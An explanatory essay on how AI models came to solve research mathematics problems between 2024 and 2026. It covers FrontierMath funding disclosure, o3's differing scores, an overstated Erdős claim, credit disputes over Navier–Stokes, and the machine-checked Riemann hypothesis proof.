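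According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned and owned 300 problems and had the statements and solutions of all but 50. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the scores, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else. It also needed permission to name OpenAI in public, which it requested before the November launch and received only shortly before the o3 announcement. These terms explain why the public learned the sponsor's name late. But the contract had always allowed Epoch to tell contributors that an AI company was paying, and Epoch admits that many of them did not know.

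Epoch meant to use the 50 withheld problems to test models on questions whose solutions no AI developer had. OpenAI would own these problems too, and would see the questions but not the solutions. But in January 2025 Epoch was still finalising the set, so it could not yet have checked o3's score with it. Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, said he believed OpenAI had reported the score accurately, but that Epoch could not vouch for it until it had run its own test.

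Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch said that OpenAI had agreed not to train on the problems. The agreement was verbal, and outsiders could not check whether OpenAI kept it. Even without training on a test, a company can raise its reported score by using the test to choose among versions of a model. Suppose it has twenty versions that would each average 20 percent on 180 problems, and luck typically moves a version's score by about three points. If the company tests all twenty and reports the best score, that score will be about 25 or 26 percent. There is no evidence that OpenAI did this, and it could explain only a small part of a rise from 2 to 25 percent.

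The worst suspicion was that the model had memorised the solutions to most of the problems. The scores are some evidence against this, because such a model should have scored far above 25 percent.

In January, Fortune (2025) called the affair "a bit of a benchmarking scandal" and advised readers to look very closely at whatever OpenAI released next. Epoch apologised for its poor communication and promised to tell future contributors about funding and data access before they took part. By April 2026, Our World in Data's *Share of FrontierMath problems solved correctly by AI models* (2026) presented the scores with a note that OpenAI had funded the test and had exclusive access to part of it. Epoch withheld a larger share of the problems from OpenAI for the harder Tier 4.

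### o3's two scores

Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, announced the o3 result on a livestream. He said that OpenAI was seeing over 25 percent internally "in aggressive test-time compute settings", according to BusinessGhana. Four months later OpenAI released a model called o3, which solved about 10 percent when Epoch tested it. *OpenAI’s o3* (Crouse, 2025) dates Epoch's results to 18 April.

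Epoch offered several possible reasons, quoted in GizmoTechGuru's *Behind the Numbers* (2025). OpenAI might have used more test-time compute, or a better scaffold (the software around a model that runs its code and manages its attempts). OpenAI had also tested on 180 problems, and Epoch on a different set of 290.

The change of problems probably can't explain the whole gap. A score of 25 percent on 180 problems is about 45 right answers. If the newer set still contained those 45 problems, a model that solved only them would score more than 15 percent on it. In that case, the rest of the gap must have come from the computing, the scaffold or the model.

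OpenAI confirmed that the model had changed. Wenda Zhou, a member of its technical staff, said the company had optimised the released o3 for speed, cost and everyday use, according to Candid.Technology. OpenAI's smaller o4-mini and o3-mini-high both did better than o3, its most prominent reasoning model, in Epoch's mathematics test.

The 25 percent was a real result, and OpenAI's December results also included a lower figure that matched Epoch's. Chen had mentioned the unusual setting. But a subscriber who read in December that o3 solved a quarter of these problems, and in April found a model called o3 in the menu, would naturally have assumed they were the same model. ARC Prize also found that the released o3 did worse on its puzzles than the December version. The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured* sensibly advised caution about results from unpublished models.

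OpenAI's way of reporting results changed less than readers' way of treating them. When it announced GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Fortune (2026) compared successive versions of the announcement. A score for Anthropic's Fable 5.1 was 87.8 percent soon after publication, 78 percent three hours later and 83 percent the next day. Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3, a later ARC Prize test, had risen from 98.6 percent in a draft for journalists to 99.99 percent. An OpenAI spokesperson called adjustments between a draft and the final version normal. That explains the change to Astra's score, but not why Fable's score kept changing after publication.

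### Ten "unsolved" problems

The mathematician Paul Erdős posed many problems, and many of them remain unsolved. Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester runs a website that lists them. In October 2025, OpenAI researchers described on X what GPT-5 had done with the list, and they made the claim stronger as they repeated it.

eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* traces the sequence. It began with a modest post. The mathematician Mark Sellke then counted ten problems "listed as open" that GPT-5 had identified, and eleven more on which he said it had got part of the way. OpenAI's vice president for science, Kevin Weil, turned this into "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems", all of them open for decades.

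Weil's wording was inaccurate, unlike Sellke's. *Did OpenAI’s latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?* (Nusca, 2025) reports that Bloom called Weil's post "a dramatic misrepresentation". On Bloom's site, "open" meant only that he personally knew of no paper with a solution, and GPT-5 had found such papers. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the episode embarrassing. Weil's post disappeared, and OpenAI staff who had spread the claim apologised.

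The phrase "found solutions" was easy to misread because it can mean either working out a solution or looking one up. The Decoder was more critical of Sébastien Bubeck, an OpenAI researcher, writing that he had used the same phrase while knowing what GPT-5 had actually contributed.

In the same exchange, Bloom called GPT-5's ability to search the literature "already useful and impressive enough". He maintains the list, and the model had found published solutions he had missed to ten of its problems. Such solutions can be hard to find because a paper may not mention Erdős, or may use different terms from the ones a specialist would search for. Terence Tao likewise thought that AI could help mathematicians soonest with tedious work such as literature searches. An accurate post about the ten solutions would have been good news for mathematicians, though probably for fewer people outside the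 field.

In May 2026, OpenAI made its next big Erdős claim, announcing that a model had disproved one of his conjectures. This time it also released a paper in which nine outside mathematicians checked, shortened and discussed the proof, according to The Decoder's *The first AI proof worthy of math's top journal landed*. Live Science's *OpenAI's internal AI model just solved an 80-year-old math problem* quotes Bloom, one of the nine, as calling the original proof completely valid, though people had improved it a good deal. Arora (2026), in *OpenAI says its AI cracked a maths problem unsolved since 1946*, still reminded readers of the October mistake the day after the announcement.

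First Proof, a challenge with unpublished problems that began in February 2026, guards against the October mistake in another way. Somebody already knows a correct answer to each problem, but a model can't find it in an old paper. The organisers need new problems for every round, which takes a lot of work.

### Credit for Navier–Stokes

By September 2026 people were arguing less about whether a result was true than about who deserved credit for it. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced that an unreleased model had settled a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Hours earlier, Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, had released results on closely related equations. They had used several companies' models, including OpenAI's Codex.

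OpenAI says that it began on 1 September, after hearing a rumour that two of the Millennium Prize Problems had been solved, and that it later realised the rumour was about Buckmaster and Alpöge. It denies that its researchers or agents saw any of the pair's work before they released it. It thinks it unlikely, but "cannot rule out", that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models. It also points out that the proofs differ, and acknowledges that the pair were first with one of the related results.

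*Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field*, an AFP report in The Straits Times, says that Buckmaster accused OpenAI of copying the pair's unusual approach, but his written statement was more cautious. According to CNN's *OpenAI says it has solved one of math's 'Millennium Problems'*, he had not seen OpenAI's proof, did not know whether it had used the pair's data, and wrote that he was "not accusing anyone of anything".

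Even by OpenAI's account, the rumour probably helped, because a company has much more reason to spend millions of dollars on a famous problem if it hears that the problem has been solved. The question about training data is harder to settle, because only OpenAI can inspect what its models learned from. Mario Rodríguez Mestre had the same difficulty when he suspected that Claude had learned about his enzyme system from his own group.

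Other people also had a claim to credit. The European Mathematical Society (2026) called OpenAI's announcement a milestone, but said the solution followed a strategy closely related to one suggested by Diego Córdoba, Luis Martínez-Zoroa and Fan Zheng. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, told Quanta Magazine that Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa were the heroes of the story.

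Twenty-five Fields Medallists published a letter on 11 September, which Tao (2026) posted on his blog under the title *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They argued that a famous problem matters mainly because solving it has usually required new ideas, which other mathematicians then spend years simplifying and teaching. A company that uses the problem as a benchmark can stop once it has the answer. The medallists also complained that companies rushed to announce solutions before anyone had written them up properly or cited earlier work, and said this raised serious questions of attribution and plagiarism.

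More than 7,000 people had signed by 18 September, according to Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, objected on the same site that mathematicians' idea of understanding had changed before. The proof that classifies the finite simple groups, for example, runs to thousands of pages, more than any one person can fully absorb. He expected mathematicians to learn to interpret AI's proofs as they had learned to interpret one another's. His reply answers the worry about understanding fairly well, but it doesn't address the problem of researchers' ideas appearing in other people's announcements.

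OpenAI then helped set up an independent group of mathematicians to advise it. The group issued guidelines on how companies should publish their discoveries. The Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI said it had followed them, except that it refused the group's request for companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that outsiders can't use.

### How much to discount an announcement

A reader who can't check a claim has to consider how often the company announces things that turn out to be false. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company has 100 possible breakthroughs and 20 of them are real, so the reader starts by giving each one a 20 percent chance of being real. The company announces 90 percent of the real ones (18). If it is careless, it also announces 30 percent of the false ones (24). Only 18 of the 42 announcements are then true, so the reader should give each one a 43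 percent chance of being true.

If the company is more careful and announces only 5 percent of the false ones, there are 4 false announcements beside the 18 true ones, so an announcement has an 82 percent chance of being true. Readers are therefore right to be much more sceptical of the careless company, even though its model is equally good.

Now suppose outside experts check each announced result and approve 95 percent of the true ones and 5 percent of the false ones.

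| Share of false results that the company announces | Belief after the announcement | Belief after experts approve |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 43% | 93% |
| 5% | 82% | 99% |

The company's reputation makes a difference of 39 points before the check and about 5 points after it. Checking therefore helps a company most when people have stopped trusting it. This may be one reason OpenAI brought in outside mathematicians in 2026.

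The three episodes of 2024 and 2025 should affect readers' trust in the results differently. Weil's post was false, which counts directly against the company's credibility. OpenAI did obtain the 25 percent score, but under conditions few users would ever have, so it is a reason to ask how a score was obtained rather than to assume it was made up. The late disclosure about FrontierMath showed that a company could leave out a fact readers needed, and they could reasonably wonder what else was missing, although the disclosure did not make any score false.

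### When doubt went too far

Nobody seems to have surveyed the public before and after any of these episodes, so their effect on public belief is unknown. Some commentators did state their conclusions publicly.

In a Bloomberg column, *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*, Olson (2025) took Weil's mistake as the latest sign that OpenAI's path to superintelligent machines was "looking ever fuzzier". She wrote that GPT-5 had scraped answers off the internet and presented them as its own. Bloom, however, said that the model had found references and OpenAI's staff had described them wrongly. Weil's careless post is good evidence about OpenAI's announcements, but we can infer very little from it about what the company's models can do.

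Doubts about the o3 score could also go too far. Even readers who rejected OpenAI's 25 percent and accepted only Epoch's 10 percent had evidence against a stall, since 10 percent was roughly five times the best score of the previous November. The multiple is approximate because the problem sets were not identical.

OpenAI's access to FrontierMath was a reason to question only OpenAI's scores. Google did not have the same access, yet Epoch measured 29 percent for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think on Tiers 1 to 3 in 2025. Google commissioned that evaluation, but doing so did not give it the answers. Anyone who dismissed the whole benchmark because OpenAI had funded it was ignoring results that the funding could not have improved.

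One doubt remains after all these corrections. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* argues that outsiders who can't see the problems don't know what a higher score means, even if the score is honest. If a new model went from 30 to 60 percent, it might have begun to think like a researcher, or it might only have solved more of the problems that turned out to need no new idea. The article recommends waiting for the model's release and trying it on a few problems, which is reasonable advice for someone who can judge the answers.

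By September 2026, it had become hard to justify doubting that the models could do serious mathematics. The 25 medallists, who had more reason than most to play down AI companies' achievements, began their letter by granting that language models could now solve major outstanding problems in many fields of mathematics.

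## Did the test scores foretell new mathematics?

At the end of 2025, a sceptic could still argue that reasoning models were good at tests and not much else. Models had helped to answer a few open questions, but mostly the questions were minor or a mathematician had done much of the work, as Ryu did with Nesterov's method. In other cases, including the ten Erdős problems that OpenAI's staff had announced in October, a model had only found an old solution. The news site Storyboard18 described the same mixture of new answers and old solutions in January 2026, when several more Erdős problems had just moved from "open" to "solved". Alberto ranks the models of that time between students and professors.

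In February, OpenAI tried an internal model on all ten problems in the first round of First Proof. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) notes that at least a couple of them had been open for years before the people who set them solved them. After hearing from experts, OpenAI thought at least five of its ten attempts were probably correct, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*. It had been confident about another attempt that turned out to be wrong. Since the solutions were unpublished, the work already showed more than skill at familiar questions.

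### The unit distance problem

In 1946 Erdős asked how often the same distance can occur among n points in a plane. In a ten-by-ten grid of dots spaced one unit apart, each row and each column has nine neighbouring pairs, which makes 180 pairs at distance 1. But the grid has 268 pairs at distance 5, because a step of 3 across and 4 up is as long as a step of 5 straight across. Shrinking the grid to a fifth of its size turns these into 268 pairs at distance 1.

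Bigger grids contain distances that occur in more directions, so the number of pairs per point keeps growing, though extremely slowly. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better. More exactly, he conjectured that for every fixed δ above zero, the largest possible number of pairs is below n^(1+δ) once n is large enough.

Although a single counterexample is often enough to refute a conjecture, no single set of dots could refute this one, because it concerns what happens as n grows. The OpenAI model that disproved it in May 2026 had to construct an infinite family of arrangements and prove that their pairs outnumber those in the old constructions by a fixed power of n. If the exponent were 0.01 (an invented figure), n^0.01 would reach 10 only when n was 10^100, so drawing dots would never have revealed the answer.

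OpenAI said the model had found the disproof autonomously during a routine evaluation, though the outside mathematicians who checked it improved it. By August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reported that the disproof had inspired further work.

### The Jacobian conjecture and the rest of July

The Jacobian conjecture, then 87 years old, concerns maps defined by polynomials. One such map sends (x, y) to (x + y², y), and another undoes it by sending (u, v) to (u − v², v). A map's Jacobian determinant measures how much the map stretches or shrinks small regions around each point. In this example, the determinant is 1 everywhere. The conjecture is that if a polynomial map's determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, some polynomial map undoes it.

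A single map refutes the conjecture if its determinant is constant and it sends two different points to the same place. Anyone with algebra software can check such a counterexample by computing the determinant and substituting the two points. In July, Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician who later worked on Navier–Stokes, posted one on X. Alberto credits Anthropic's Claude Fable with finding it alone. Terence Tao, who studied the counterexample with help from GPT-5.6, was mainly interested in how anyone could have found it. He thought it "highly unlikely" that Fable had done so by brute force.

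Ten days earlier, a publicly available model, GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, had produced a proof of the 50-year-old cycle double cover conjecture. The conjecture says that in any network that stays in one piece whenever a single link breaks, one can choose closed loops that together use every link exactly twice. The prompt told the model to work for at least eight hours, but it finished in one. By the end of July, posts on X had also announced that two more old conjectures, Dinitz–Garg–Goemans and Maxwell, were false.

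Four of these five results from May to July were disproofs, which might suggest that the models were mainly good at finding odd objects. However, the cycle double cover result was a proof, and Tao's remark is evidence against the crudest version of that explanation. On 1 August, OpenAI announced ten more results from an early version of Astra. Willison (2026) noted that the company did not say how many problems the model had tried and failed to solve. Noam Brown of OpenAI did say that Astra had failed on other major problems and wasn't "building new branches of mathematics".

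### Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes prize problem is to determine whether a smooth three-dimensional fluid flow always stays smooth or can break down, with some quantity growing without limit in finite time. On 8 September, OpenAI announced a proof that a flow can break down, through a vortex that forms and keeps intensifying.

This took far more effort than the summer's results. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that about 10,000 agents worked on the problem. They found the proof in about 88 hours, and formalising and checking it in Lean took another 17, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI*. People had chosen the problem, and the solution followed a strategy close to one other mathematicians had already suggested, so "autonomous" describes the calculation better than the whole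 project.

OpenAI solved a forced version of the problem, in which a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Such a force can make it easier to produce a breakdown, but Charles Fefferman's official problem description allows it. In October, the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for each Millennium problem, said only that the problem had "apparently" been solved and that the proof needed examination. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster announced a stronger solution on 20 November, according to Understanding AI.

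### The October release as data

OpenAI's release of 6 October comes closest to giving a success rate for this kind of work, though press counts differ. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* gives no totals but refers readers to a GitHub repository. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* gives the repository's figures as 722 manuscripts in 372 families, from roughly 4,000 problems. A family can include a main result, its consequences and alternative proofs. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day, which is why some later articles say 719. Understanding AI reports 706 results, which matches neither number.

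The counts of machine-checked proofs differ partly because people counted different things:

| With a Lean proof | Out of | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| 127 | 372 solved problems (34%) | Hindustan Times (2026) |
| 162 | 722 manuscripts (22%) | Actu Alt Plus' *OpenAI et les maths* (2026) |
| about 42% | the main results | Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) |

The first and last rows seem to measure nearly the same thing. OpenAI had promised to keep adding Lean proofs, which may explain the higher figure.

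Dividing 372 by 4,000 gives a success rate of about 9 percent, or about 3 percent if only the 127 problems with Lean proofs are counted. Both figures are uncertain. Some of the 372 families contain progress on a problem rather than a solution, and some of the unchecked proofs will be wrong. But according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, OpenAI published only the results it considered significant. The model may therefore have solved easier problems that nobody outside the company has seen.

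The choice of problems is a bigger difficulty. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that several mathematicians suggested the model itself had posed some of the questions, because they were very specific or ran against what experts believed. It adds that OpenAI did not reply when Scientific American asked. A success rate on questions that a model chose for itself would be hard to compare with anything. Andrew Sutherland of MIT wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems its model failed to solve, which would help a great deal.

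Epoch AI reports the failures as well as the successes on its FrontierMath Erdős test. Astra solved two of the 68 open problems, or 3 percent. That is close to the October figure for Lean proofs, but probably by coincidence, since the models, budgets and problems all differed. With only two successes, the true rate could be anywhere from under 1 percent to about 10 percent. Epoch AI also warns that the formal statements of the problems may contain errors. It took 50 of them from an existing Google collection and had AI write the other 18.

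The three withdrawn manuscripts all depended on the same sign error. OpenAI also revised 14 others, repairing proofs and correcting claims. According to a company representative cited in Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, about half of the results were published without full verification. Sutherland expects most of the proofs to be correct or fixable and some to contain serious mistakes.

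Correct results can also be unimportant. Kevin Buzzard looked at thirty number theory manuscripts and found seven relevant, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Only one had a Lean proof. By contrast, Roberts, in *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’*, quotes Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University as saying that one proof, concerning a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, would have earned a person "an instant Fields Medal".

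OpenAI says that nearly every result came from one agent answering one prompt, using on average about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. If so, people contributed very little to the mathematics beyond any role in choosing the problems. But OpenAI published neither the prompts nor the model, and in Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, Sutherland advises treating the single-agent claim as unverified until others can reproduce it.

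### Checking 17 million lines

The Riemann zeta function takes a complex number and returns another. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that, apart from the negative even numbers, every input for which the function returns zero has a real part of 1/2. If he was right, the prime numbers are distributed about as evenly as they could be. OpenAI's result in October was weaker than the conjecture, placing the real parts of those zeros between 1/8 and 7/8.

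Alpöge announced a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis on 20 November 2026. He had steered the work towards a method Sergei Stepanov used in 1969 to prove a similar statement in a simpler setting. Stepanov's proof relies on a calculus technique that doesn't work for whole numbers. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge says he found a substitute, a chain of transformations, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. He wrote that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end, and that his own summary of its part "might make zero sense". He released a four-page note and 17 million lines of Lean code, but no paper that a mathematician could read.

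The Lean and Mathlib communities checked the proof within about a day. Mint (2026) and International Business Times Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describe what they did:

1. Two independent tools compared the theorem in Alpöge's files with the statement of the Riemann hypothesis in Mathlib, the shared library of mathematics in Lean. They matched. Mathlib's statement is only a few lines long, so people can read it and confirm that it means what Riemann meant.
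2. The checkers exported the proof to an inert file. It contains the steps of the argument but cannot run code, so nothing hidden in the original files could interfere with the check.
3. They ran the export through Lean's official kernel and through other checkers, some of them in different programming languages. Two of the programs, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof.

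The same mistake is extremely unlikely to have got through all the checkers. The certificate covers the classical hypothesis, and Alpöge also claims a more general version. Anthropic's shares had begun trading that week, which gave the company a reason to want good news, but that could not have helped a bad proof pass the checkers.

The Clay Institute has not yet recognised the result, mostly because of its rules. Before the institute considers a prize, the solution must be published in a qualifying outlet, at least two years must pass after publication, and mathematicians must generally accept the solution, according to International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*. Alpöge has not yet written the paper. The institute's president, Martin Bridson, says the rules date from "a pre-AI era", and he has not decided whether Alpöge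 could receive the prize for a proof that relied so heavily on Claude.

Kontorovich says that checking an ordinary paper line by line should give a mathematician a deep understanding of why the result is true. He learned from the Lean check only that this result is true. Mathematicians are still reading a rival 900-page draft that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI. If it is correct, people had come very close to the proof by themselves and may even have finished first.

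### Forecasts that missed

Few people expected any of this so soon. According to Understanding AI, Tao had recently suggested 2050 for an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but his date was 24 years too late. Superforecasters (people with strong records of prediction) gave a 10 percent chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of 2026. That alone doesn't make them bad forecasters, since events given a 10 percent chance should happen about one time in ten. In August, Alberto wrote that a successor to Astra might prove the Riemann hypothesis in 2027, which was closer than most predictions but still too late.

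The test scores were a better guide than these forecasts, though some tests were much more useful than others. GPT-5 had a nearly perfect AIME score in August 2025, when no language model had solved a famous open problem, so the AIME was little help in predicting what would come next. FrontierMath's Tier 4 left more room for improvement, and its best score rose about sixfold between July 2025 and January 2026, four months before the unit distance result. That rise was a reason to expect some research results, but nobody could tell from it which problems would be solved or when.

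The rise also doesn't show that the models of 2025 already had this ability, because the models that solved the famous problems were newer and some ran for far longer. Nobody seems to have given GPT-5 the 2026 problems with the same amount of computing, which would be the fairest way to find out.

The 2026 results also got much wider news coverage. Apart from the Olympiad medals, the gains of 2024 and 2025 had appeared mostly in the technology and science press. The BBC, the Associated Press and general newspapers in many countries covered the Navier–Stokes and Riemann hypothesis results. A reader who can't follow the mathematics can still understand that a problem stood for 167 years and carries a $1 million prize, but not what a Tier 4 score means.

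### Does the skill extend beyond mathematics and code?

Understanding AI raises the serious possibility that whatever solved the Riemann hypothesis won't work far beyond abstract subjects such as mathematics and programming. Models might then solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about dangerous AI, took the opposite view, calling the hypothesis the "coal mine canary" that people had named in advance.

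The earlier evidence fits the narrower view better. In experiments with small models, training on mathematics improved programming but did little for medical questions or for following instructions. Developers can also use Lean to check millions of attempts automatically, and no such program exists for a task like planning a wedding. The 17 million lines of the Riemann proof are code, so the proof is a success in mathematics and programming, where everyone already agreed that models were strong.

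Understanding AI suggests that making AI models more capable resembles this kind of mathematics, in which case a skill confined to mathematics and code might still speed up progress in everything else. That is plausible, but developing a better training method requires experiments as well as proofs, and experiments take time and computing power.
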